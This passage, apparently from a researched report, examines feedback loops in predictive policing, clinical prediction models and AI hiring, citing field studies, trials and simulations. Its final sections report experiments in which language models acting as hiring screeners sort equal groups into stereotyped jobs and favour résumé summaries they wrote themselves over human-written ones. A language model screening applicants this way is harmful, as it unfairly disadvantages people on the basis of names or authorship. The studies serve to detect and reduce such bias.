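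The proof also assumes that discovered and reported incidents both track true crime. Ensign and colleagues concede that their solution may fail without this assumption, which plenty of evidence contradicts. The Markup cites federal figures showing that victims reported only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020. The agency behind those figures found white victims less likely to report violent crime than Black or Latino victims. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a study covering 1973 to 2005 that found non-white victims less likely to report. So reports may be skewed in different directions at different times and for different crimes.

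Policing also affects whether residents report incidents. Isaac describes research that found a net loss of about 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee after officers beat a man named Frank Jude. If heavy or violent policing makes residents stop calling, reported incidents are also part of the feedback loop, and a filter that leaves them unchanged will miss this effect. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) points out that existing fixes target systems trained on arrests, and argues for a method that works with any data source.

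### When patrols prevent the crimes they might have recorded

The urn model leaves out deterrence, which is a major omission. An officer in the model can find a crime but cannot prevent one.

Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied PredPol in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. Comparing patrolled boxes with others would have been misleading, because PredPol chose the boxes with the highest predicted crime. Jabri used an administrative change instead. Until 20 November 2019, the daytime maps were based on assaults, car break-ins, vehicle thefts, robberies and calls about gunshots. The department then added residential and commercial burglary, which changed the boxes on the maps. PredPol kept calculating the old maps, but officers no longer received them.

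The old list therefore still identified high-risk boxes after officers stopped receiving it. Jabri compared boxes on the old list before and after the change, adjusting for each box's history and for whether it also appeared on the new maps. The department did not record where its cars went, so the estimates describe the effect of putting a box on the map, regardless of what officers then did.

Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30%. Crime also fell when Jabri included the eight neighbouring boxes, which suggests that offenders had not just moved round the corner. Other kinds of record grew:

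| Type of incident | Effect of putting a box on the map | Did PredPol use it? | Resulting loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | Down by about 3 per 1,000 boxes | Yes, for most types | Counteracts the prediction |
| Calls about gunshots | Up by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 | Yes | Reinforces the prediction |
| Traffic incidents | Up by about 0.8 per 1,000 (weaker evidence) | No | None, unless the force adds them |

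Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the crime types used for prediction. Where patrols deter burglary or robbery, recorded crime in the box falls, so its prediction falls and officers move elsewhere. Where patrols generate records, as with traffic stops, the prediction would rise and officers would return. In this jurisdiction the fall in serious crime was several times larger than the rise in gunshot calls, so the loop as a whole probably worked against runaway. The model would still have learned something false, because a box with little recorded crime under patrol may not be safe without it.

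The results on arrests are less reassuring. For serious violent crime, arrests of white people in the mapped boxes fell by 0.34 per 1,000 boxes per shift, from an estimated 0.41 without the map. Arrests of Black people hardly changed from about 0.99. The racial gap therefore grew mainly because officers arrested fewer white people. The evidence for a difference was weak inside the boxes (p = 0.085; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8.5% of the time) and stronger when the surrounding boxes were included (p = 0.019). For traffic incidents, the disparity came from more arrests of Black people.

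Other field tests disagree about how much crime these patrols prevent. In Mohler and colleagues' Los Angeles trial, crime fell by an average of 7.4% with PredPol's maps and 3.5% with human analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the software did better. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that several of the Los Angeles study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol. It also describes a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no meaningful drop in property crime. If patrols in some cities deter little crime, deterrence would do little to counteract the feedback in Jabri's loop there, and the crimes that patrols discover would matter more.

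### A randomised trial of arrests

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the Los Angeles trial to test directly for racial bias. Each day between November 2011 and January 2013, a random draw decided whether officers in three police divisions received 20 boxes chosen by the algorithm or 20 chosen by an analyst. The officers did not know which map they had. The algorithm used data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report.

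Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but arrests across each division stayed level or fell slightly. The researchers attribute the increase to the algorithm choosing boxes with more crime, since arrests per crime did not rise. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and other days, either inside the boxes (p = 0.40) or across the divisions (p = 0.70).

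This is good evidence that switching from analysts to PredPol did not immediately change the racial mix of arrests. The researchers acknowledge that it can't show the mix was fair, because the analysts' maps may have been just as biased. They also had no data on stops that ended without an arrest. They warn that pessimism may be justified if a force predicts discretionary crimes or arrests instead.

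The trial was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. It randomised days within the same divisions, so an incident recorded on an algorithm day entered the records that both the algorithm and the analysts used afterwards. Any feedback that built up over the months would have affected both kinds of day and largely cancelled out in the comparison. To detect a loop, a trial would have to assign each district to one method for a long period and keep the districts' records separate.

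Isaac, who had co-written the Oakland simulation, disputed the finding on other grounds. After adjusting for population, he found that arrests of Black residents inside the boxes tripled on algorithm days in one division and rose by 122% in another. But Black residents made up only 3.4% of the first division's population, so a small number of arrests could produce a large rate. His significance tests also treated rates per 100,000 people as counts of arrests, which makes the result suggestive at best. His objection to the choice of data is stronger, because more than 40% of all arrests in one division were for minor offences such as loitering and drug possession, which had little to do with the burglaries and car thefts on the maps.

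### Maps that officers may not have followed

The Markup and Gizmodo obtained more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions, made between 2018 and 2021, from an unsecured server. The neighbourhoods with the most predictions tended to have more Black, Latino and low-income residents than their cities as a whole, and many whiter and richer areas went years without a prediction. In a 2018 paper, PredPol's founders calculated that the algorithm would have subjected Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and acknowledged that such algorithms could create a feedback loop. Such a loop also requires officers to act on the predictions. The founders devised a version that spread patrols more evenly, but the company did not adopt it. MacDonald said the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

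These figures show an unequal pattern of predictions, which could have come from the records the software used. The reporters collected arrest data from 11 departments to find out what effect the predictions had. The Markup's methodology article (2021) reports that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day. Places with many predictions tended to have high arrest rates in general, so the software seems to have been recommending areas where officers already spent their time.

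The Buena Vista housing complex in Elgin shows how hard it is to separate the software's effect from that of other policing. Police made 121 arrests there in less than three years, and PredPol issued 2,900 predictions for it over 29 months, compared with 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away. The deputy chief said that officers were there because of other police programmes. If so, policing shaped the predictions without being shaped by them, and there was no feedback loop. *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (Route Fifty, 2023), a republished analysis by The Markup, reports that officials in Plainfield, New Jersey, said they had never used PredPol to direct patrols.

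Jabri's results, however, suggest that officers in one jurisdiction did act on the mapped boxes, since calls about gunshots there would probably not have risen otherwise. The strength of the loop therefore varies between departments that bought the same product.

### British systems and current use

Most of the agencies that answered The Markup in 2021 said they no longer used PredPol, which had by then renamed itself Geolitica. Kent Police, the first British force to try it, had cancelled its contract after finding it "challenging" to show that the program reduced crime. Police still use prediction in other forms, and in Britain much of it now concerns people instead of places.

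The most detailed account is *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, an investigation by Wilding and Burgess that WIRED and Liberty Investigates published in June 2026. It covers Avon and Somerset Police, who built at least 23 models to score people on risks such as committing burglary, going missing or suffering domestic abuse. The reporters obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of these models, and an independent auditing firm concluded that most of the 13 produced a high proportion of false alarms. In the burglary model, fewer than one in ten people flagged as high-risk would offend. The force says it never deployed that model.

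A model still in use scores likely offenders. According to the force's 2025 data, it identifies only a third of the people who go on to offend, and a quarter of the people it flags do not go on to offend. One man on the system, John Pegram, learned that he had no score because the police had not linked him to an offence in the previous two years. This rule could create a version of the patrol loop for individuals. A high score could bring more police attention, which could lead to another recorded offence, and that offence would keep the person in the scoring pool. The investigation doesn't establish that this happened to anyone.

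Some of the models would now be difficult to examine. Bristol City Council stopped using two that scored children's risk of exploitation after staff found that vulnerable children were missing from the results. When outside reviewers then asked for the source code and the list of variables, nobody could find either.

Police use of such tools is growing. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) cites a map of more than 70 AI tools that police use in England and Wales, though many of these do not predict crime. RUSI's *Police.AI* describes predictive analytics as a rapidly expanding use that several forces have adopted. Amnesty International UK's *UK police forces supercharging racism crime predicting tech* says that West Midlands Police have also used maps of places to predict knife crime since 2021 and serious violence since 2022, and that the system was wrong eight times out of ten. In August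 2026, Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* listed Avon and Somerset among the forces still using software for risk prediction.

### No study has followed the loop all the way round

No field study has yet observed a complete runaway loop in policing, in which predictions bring patrols, patrols add records, and the new records further concentrate later patrols over many rounds. Under PredPol's formula, a new record in a box always raises that box's next prediction, but whether a prediction brings a patrol depends on the department. Jabri measured how being marked on the map affected an area's records and found both increases and decreases, but did not trace how those records altered later maps.

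Isaac did look for another kind of feedback over time. He suspected that officers under pressure to improve crime figures might change what they recorded once PredPol arrived, so he examined the digits in monthly property crime counts for signs of manipulation. He found no significant effect in any of the three Los Angeles divisions during the trial. Irregularities increased in one division afterwards, but the evidence was borderline, and the method can detect only certain kinds of false reporting.

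The main obstacle is a lack of data. A researcher would need the maps that officers received, the routes they drove, and records that distinguish crimes officers discovered from crimes reported to them, all for several years and for comparable districts without the software. The jurisdiction Jabri studied kept no record of where officers patrolled. The Markup's reporters filed more than 100 requests for public records, but only one of the 38 agencies supplied more than a few days of data on when officers had visited the boxes, and that agency's data were sparse.

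Researchers have therefore continued to rely on simulation. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) models Baltimore. After about a year, its simulated patrols were spread less evenly across neighbourhoods than on the first day.

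## Medical predictions that help bring about their outcome

Doctors use predictions to change what happens to patients. A warning that a patient's kidneys are about to fail is useful only if a doctor acts on it and the kidneys sometimes recover. Predictions in medicine therefore affect outcomes by design, an effect researchers have struggled to observe in policing. This causes problems when a hospital uses those outcomes to judge the model or train its replacement.

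### Refusing treatment because of a poor prognosis

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate the danger with an invented example. It concerns ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. ECMO takes a lot of staff and equipment and often causes complications, so a hospital might decide not to offer it to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. Events then unfold like this:

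1. The hospital trains a model on records from 2015 to 2020. For a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, the model predicts a 9% chance of survival.
2. From 2020, the hospital applies its 10% cutoff. Doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies.
3. The death goes into the records as a correct prediction, along with the deaths of other transplant patients whom doctors turned down for the same reason.
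4. In 2025 the hospital retrains the model. Survival among transplant patients has fallen because none of them got ECMO, and the prediction drops to 0%.

If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer tries ECMO on these patients. A bank has a similar problem with the applicants it rejects, but it can see that it has no repayment data for them. The hospital has an outcome for every patient, so its records look complete.

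The harm depends on whether ECMO would have worked. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a high risk of death can mean that ECMO is futile, as for some people with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant. Other patients, including some transplant recipients, might benefit despite an equally high risk. A model that predicts only the risk of death doesn't distinguish between these groups.

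### When a good warning looks wrong

A prediction can also prevent its outcome by prompting treatment that works. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. The model warns that a patient's blood pressure will collapse within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, and a hospital that judges it by accuracy may switch it off.

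Retraining a model on this misleading record can make its predictions wrong. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of QRISK3, a score for cardiovascular risk. People with high scores may get blood pressure drugs that lower their risk. A new model trained on their records would underestimate the danger of high blood pressure.

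They also consider a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and whose doctors treat in proportion to the model's risk score. Suppose treatment reaches full strength at a score of 60%. A score of 50% then leads to fairly strong treatment, which cuts the risk to about 17%. The retrained model predicts 17%, so doctors treat lightly and the risk rises to 39%. Further rounds of retraining bring the risk to 24% and then 34%, and it eventually settles at 30%. The score now matches the patient's risk, but that risk is three times what it would be with full treatment.

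### Better discrimination, more deaths

Researchers usually judge a medical model on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients. The common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gave a random patient who had the outcome a higher score than a random patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is whether outcomes happen about as often as predicted.

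van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can keep or even improve its discrimination after deployment while it harms patients. Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It decides to reserve radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

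The table applies invented numbers to this example, with 100 patients in each group. Survival means being alive after six months.

| | Model's prediction | Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | After: only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% survive | 70 survive | 70 survive |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% survive | 40 survive | 20 survive |
| Total survivors | 110 | 110 | 90 |
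| AUC | | 0.65 | 0.75 |

After deployment, twenty more patients die and the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. Before deployment, there are 110 × 90 = 9,900 ways to pair a survivor with someone who died. The survivor has the higher score in 4,200 pairs and the same score in 4,500. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (4,200 + 2,250) ÷ 9,900 = 0.65. Afterwards there are still 9,900 pairs, but the figures are 5,600 and 3,700, which give 0.75. The model separates the two groups better because the hospital has widened the gap between their survival rates.

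A calibration check would reveal a problem here, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Retraining would lower the prediction to 20%. The check would then find no error, but these patients would still go without radiotherapy.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only in two circumstances. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only for patients to whom the treatment makes no difference. A model that passes the calibration test both times has therefore done nothing to improve treatment decisions.

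A useful model can fail tests of both discrimination and calibration. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat the patients the model labels high-risk, and only 15 of them deteriorate. Treatment guided by the model prevents 25 patients from deteriorating, but the model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56, and its predictions for the high-risk group are now far too high.

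So a change in AUC means little unless one knows whom doctors treated before they used the model. If they now treat only patients with a good prognosis, a rise in AUC indicates harm if they used to treat everyone, but benefit if they used to treat no one. Both conclusions reverse if doctors instead use the model to select the patients at highest risk for treatment.

These rules hold only in a simple setting, with two groups of patients, one treatment, an unchanged mix of patients, and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals rarely fit that description, but the basic situation is realistic. Doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. In the researchers' numerical experiments, harmful models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC of some rose by more than 0.1.

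### Simulating the next model

Akhil Vaid and colleagues tested what happens to later models in a 2023 simulation. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, they used 130,000 critical care admissions at two institutions, in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care, and the simulation changed patients' outcomes as if doctors had acted on the predictions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives these results:

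| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a kidney model, then trains a new mortality model | The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged, so a loss of specificity means more false alarms. The kidney scenario matters most for investigating a loop. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so a model that predicts kidney injury can distort the data for a mortality model that the hospital has not yet built. An investigator who examined only the mortality model would find no earlier version of it that could have caused the distortion.

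Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, kept the model fixed to isolate the effect of treatment on measured performance. When the model flagged an untreated patient, their simulation sometimes added a treatment, which sometimes prevented the bad outcome. The measured AUC fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model itself was no worse. In further simulations, a rise of 16 percentage points in the chance of treatment produced errors of about 40% in measured sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model flags) and about 65% in the measured share of alarms that are correct.

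Leaving a model alone can also make its predictions worse, because patients and medical practice change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared retraining schedules from 2018 to 2023 for a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The average AUC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Retraining may have helped because a forecast for planning beds gives doctors less reason to change the outcome than a warning of death does.

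### Sepsis alerts in real hospitals

Much of the field evidence concerns sepsis, where early treatment can save lives. In the largest recent study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) examined 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. All four had adopted the second version of a model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using this version. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

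The study counted a patient as having sepsis if organ function had worsened and a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, and so help create the record by which the alert is judged correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. It may also have favoured the new version in the comparison, because doctors saw its alerts but not those of the old version, which ran in the background.

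They offer as reassurance that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. But those alerts may have influenced the historical rates, which makes the first reassurance weaker. The hospitals had also tuned the new model on their own past records. If those records came from a period when the first version was in use, the new model learned partly from care that the earlier alerts had affected. A silent test of both versions would have given cleaner evidence, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not turn them off.

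Even the headline accuracy depends on how researchers count predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied the same Epic model in 31,951 hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.86 when the researchers used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately.

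None of these figures shows whether patients did better. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* reports that another sepsis model performed about as well in use at five hospitals as it had before deployment, with 91% sensitivity and 94% specificity. The results would be the same whether the alerts had no effect or led doctors to treat sepsis sooner and save lives, since a patient who survives sepsis still counts as a sepsis case.

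Studies that measured deaths are more encouraging but not conclusive. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, in 6,877 patients at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7% in relative terms, when staff confirmed an alert within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates this study at serious risk of bias. Staff probably respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or the ward has enough nurses, and either could affect survival. The review also cites a before-and-after study of a different model that found a 17% relative reduction in deaths after adjusting for trends and patient mix.

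Sepsis alerts prompt treatment, so these studies could never have revealed the harm in the ECMO example, which comes from withholding it.

### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Developers in Scotland had to deal with the feedback problem in SPARRA, a national system that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates the scores every month for most of the population, and general practitioners (GPs) can use them to plan extra care. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13.

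*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was trained on records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018. GPs could see version 3's scores throughout that period. If they gave extra care to people with a certain risk factor and kept them out of hospital, version 4 would treat the factor as fairly harmless. Once version 4 replaced version 3, those people would get lower scores and might lose the care that had been protecting them.

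Liley and colleagues couldn't measure the size of this effect because version 3 was available across Scotland, which left no comparison group. The same problem affects their evidence that version 4 is better. The 50,000 people ranked highest by version 4 included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than the 50,000 ranked highest by version 3. But any admissions that GPs prevented by acting on version 3 would have made version 3 look worse.

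The proposed solution is to show GPs whichever of the version 3 and version 4 scores is higher. This protects people whose risk version 4 underestimates, but slightly worsens discrimination and calibration. It also keeps version 3's overestimates, and a future version 5 would have the same problem with two predecessors. Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, the developers' own account, says that version 4 will soon replace version 3 but does not mention the combined score.

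SPARRA also limits feedback by rarely changing its model. Version 3 kept the same formula for a decade, and Public Health Scotland plans to run version 4 without repeated retraining. When the developers tested a model trained on data up to 2015, they found no significant decline in its performance on new data over the next two years.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which hospitals, wards or teams get the model, then compare how patients fare with and without it. In a trial of the radiotherapy policy, researchers would look for the 20 extra deaths and ignore the AUC. The main drawbacks are expense and time. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that such trials typically take at least a year and that the model may be out of date by the end. Balcarcel and colleagues add that results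 from one hospital may not apply to another with different patients.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose something closer to a permanent small trial. A random group of patients, called a holdout set, gets ordinary care without a score, and the next model learns only from them. Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. Women in the holdout set would be more likely to go without aspirin they needed, so they would face extra risk to keep the score accurate for everyone else. Women who received a score but no treatment could not adequately replace the holdout set, because their doctors had reasons for not treating them.

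Under the researchers' assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout set grows no faster than the population to the power of two-thirds. A population eight times as large therefore has at most about four times the cost, or half as much per person. This makes holdouts most attractive for large national scores like SPARRA. But *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls for careful ethical review, and Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding a tool becomes harder to defend once it is part of standard care.

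Another approach is to predict what would happen under each treatment. For the patients in the radiotherapy table, such a model would predict 70% survival with or without radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with it or 20% without it for fast-growing ones. The hospital could then treat only the fast-growing tumours, and 110 patients would still survive, with half as many treatments.

This addresses the cause of the problem, but it needs data, ideally from randomised trials, on similar patients who did and did not get the treatment. Ordinary records are enough only if researchers can adjust for everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome, and they can never fully verify that they have. A strict cutoff makes this harder, because after five years without ECMO for transplant patients, the hospital would have no recent records of how ECMO affects them.

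Hospitals can also keep updating a conventional model and monitor it more carefully. Vaid and colleagues recommend simulating the update plan at each hospital first and recording which patients' care the predictions influenced. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that little established guidance exists on updating these models safely.

Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the monitoring by estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back before calculating accuracy. In the earlier example with 100 high-risk patients, 15 of those patients and 10 low-risk patients deteriorated, so the model appears to catch 15 of 25 cases, or 60%. Adding back the 25 cases that treatment prevented gives the true figure of 40 out of 50, or 80%.

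The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect, so it also needs trial data or well-adjusted records. It works only for models that make a single prediction per patient or hospital stay, which rules out Epic's sepsis model because it recalculates its score every 15 minutes.

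## Hiring systems that create and repeat their own biases

Employers, like banks, don't learn how the applicants they turn down would have done, so they can't tell from their records when a rejection was a mistake. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has the same problem if an employer lets it choose applicants and then tells it only how each hire turned out. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models in this position start to favour some groups for some jobs, even when the groups differ only in their names.

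### Forty jobs in Toma City

The experiment is a game that psychologists first designed for people. The model acts as a hiring consultant in an invented town and fills 40 jobs, one at a time. The town's residents come from four ancestral villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The jobs fall into four categories. One includes lawyers and bankers, and another includes janitors and cashiers.

One person from each village applies for each job, and the model's only information about the applicants is their village. It picks one, receives feedback on whether that person suited the job, and earns a point if so. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job. The researchers ran the game 30 times per condition.

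The feedback loop runs through the conversation, with no retraining during the game. Each choice adds a result to the record that the model reads before its next choice.

Wu and colleagues measured the outcome with a stratification index, which shows how far the model sorted the villages into different kinds of work. For each village, they took the share p of its hires that fell into each job category and calculated the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. With four categories, entropy is 2 when a village's hires are spread evenly and 0 when they are all in one category. The index is

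2 − the average entropy across villages.

It therefore runs from 0, where every village gets an even mix of work, to 2, where each village does only one kind. It doesn't measure how many jobs each village gets, so a model that hired Tufa applicants for everything would score close to 0.

Choosing at random scores 0.25, because each village gets only about ten jobs, which rarely split evenly by chance. People who played the game scored 0.84. The frontier models (the most capable ones tested) averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. A score of 0.84 would mean that about 77% of a village's hires were in one category, if the rest were spread evenly across the others. A score of 1.39 would mean about 90%, and 1.83 about 98%.

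To check whether the models already had these preferences, the researchers gave them single vacancies with no history. Across 400 such choices, the index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, depending on the model and prompt. Wu and colleagues compare this with the random score of 0.25, but that standard is too lenient because 400 random choices would score only about 0.02. A few models may have had slight preferences from the start, but none scored close to 1.39.

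The results differed when the applicants were labelled White, Black, Hispanic and Asian and the jobs matched common stereotypes. The two models tested scored between 1.21 and 1.52 and tended to give each group the same kind of work in every run, which suggests this bias came mostly from their training data. With the invented villages, the pairings varied more from run to run, as expected if early results in the game decided them.

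### One early success is enough

Suppose the model first hires a Tufa applicant as a lawyer, with a 90% chance of success. When a banker's job comes up, the model has one success on record for Tufa applicants in this kind of work and no record for any other group, so it picks a Tufa applicant again. If the fifth Tufa hire fails, the model still prefers a group with four successes out of five to a group with no record. By the tenth job in that category, it may never have tried a Reku applicant.

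The hiring model doesn't explore, meaning it doesn't choose some options that don't look best in order to learn about them. In Ensign and colleagues' urn model, early luck also determined how patrols were divided between two equal districts. But that model chose districts in proportion to their records, so the less favoured one still got some visits. When a model always picks the group with the best record, the other groups have no chance to build a record of their own.

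All applicants are equally suitable, so every way of choosing among them earns an average score of 36 out of 40. An employer who checked only how well its hires performed would not notice the problem.

Newer and larger models generally sorted the villages more strictly than older and smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results, so they are quicker to favour a group that has done well. A weaker model that chooses more haphazardly explores by accident. The newer models do better on standard bias tests, but those tests consist of single questions and can't detect a bias that takes several rounds to form.

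The researchers also ran the game with real differences between the villages. Each village had a 90% success rate in one job category and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. Afterwards, they asked two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which village was best in each category. The models were right 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and they named the worst village almost as often (23.3%). Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. But the test was hard, because even a model that tried every village equally would have had only two or three results per village in each job category in the shorter game, which is too few to tell 90% from 85%.

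### Paying for variety

Wu and colleagues tried many ways to reduce the sorting:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Let the model reason and act through a standard agent framework | GPT-4o still scored 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.42 |
| Cut every applicant's chance of success to 10% | Scores fell, but only two combinations of model and prompt beat random choice |
| Use realistic success rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job | GPT-4o, the fairest model at 10%, scored 0.82, or 0.60 when it reasoned first |
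| Ask for fair decisions, or mention equality or diversity as a value | Some improvement, but much less than from a bonus |
| Pay a bonus for variety | Almost all models scored below random choice |

Lower success rates help because failures lead the model to try someone else. At the 10% rate, Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first.

The bonus changes the model's objective. On top of the usual point for a successful hire, the model earns 1 ÷ (1 + the number of people already hired from that village for that kind of work). After three Tufa hires, a fourth would earn a bonus of 0.25, while a first Reku hire would earn 1. If the model estimates that Tufa applicants succeed 90% of the time, a fourth Tufa hire is worth 1.15 points on average, so the Reku applicant is worth more if their estimated chance of success is above 15%. Most models responded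 to this incentive better than people did, although Gemini remained biased.

In a version of the game where each village was secretly suited to one kind of work, the bonus lowered the success rate by discouraging correct choices. An employer would need to know whether groups really differ in this way before using the bonus, and a model that has never explored can't provide that information.

More detail about applicants also lowered the index. In a version about placing refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education lowered it by an average of 0.70. Irrelevant details, such as hair colour and the shape of a tattoo, lowered it by 0.42. The main result may therefore apply less strongly to real hiring, where a résumé gives a model much more information than the name of a village. Even with age and education included, Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7.

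The game also unrealistically gives the model immediate, accurate feedback after every hire. Real employers may wait months to learn whether someone suits a job, and many never give the result to the screening software. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and the trend towards stricter sorting may not have continued. Still, the experiment shows that a language model can develop a bias between equal groups in as few as 40 decisions, without any retraining.

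### Résumés in the model's own style

Language models now work on both sides of hiring, since applicants use them to write résumés and employers use them to read the results. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favours text it wrote itself. (The same habit causes trouble when developers use models to grade other models.)

The researchers started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use, each with a short opening summary of the applicant's strengths. They deleted the summary and had a language model write a new one of similar length from the rest of the résumé. They then showed the same model both summaries, in random order, and asked which was stronger. Both described the same person, so the applicant's qualifications could not explain a preference.

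Eight of the nine models tested preferred their own summaries. Xu and colleagues adjusted for measurable features of the text, such as length, tone, vocabulary and similarity to the rest of the résumé, in case the models simply wrote better. The larger models still showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. Each figure is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. GPT-4o, at 82%, picks its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, had a gap of 28%, and the smallest model showed no significant preference for its own work.

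Statistical adjustments can miss aspects of good writing, so the researchers also asked 18 people to judge samples of the summaries without knowing who wrote them. The three models they checked this way tended to choose their own summary even when the judges thought the human-written one was better.

It is less clear whether the models favour their own writing in particular or machine writing in general. When GPT-4o compared its summaries with those of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, it preferred DeepSeek's by 39 percentage points before any adjustment. DeepSeek preferred its own summaries to those of both rivals. But when the researchers used the human judgements to account for quality, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's. Either way, an applicant who writes without AI faces the same disadvantage.

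To estimate the effect on job seekers, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five people's original résumés and the screening model's rewrites of them, and the model selected four of the ten for interviews. A neutral screener would pick two of each kind on average. Averaged over three models, the rewritten résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Real applicants differ in their qualifications as well as their prose, so the effect in a real applicant pool could be much smaller.

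Two remedies reduced the preference:

| Model | Original gap | After telling it to ignore who wrote the text | After a majority vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Some of the large improvement from the vote may be noise. Adding two voters that decide by coin flip would halve any gap, bringing GPT-4o's down to 41%, without helping an employer find the best applicant.

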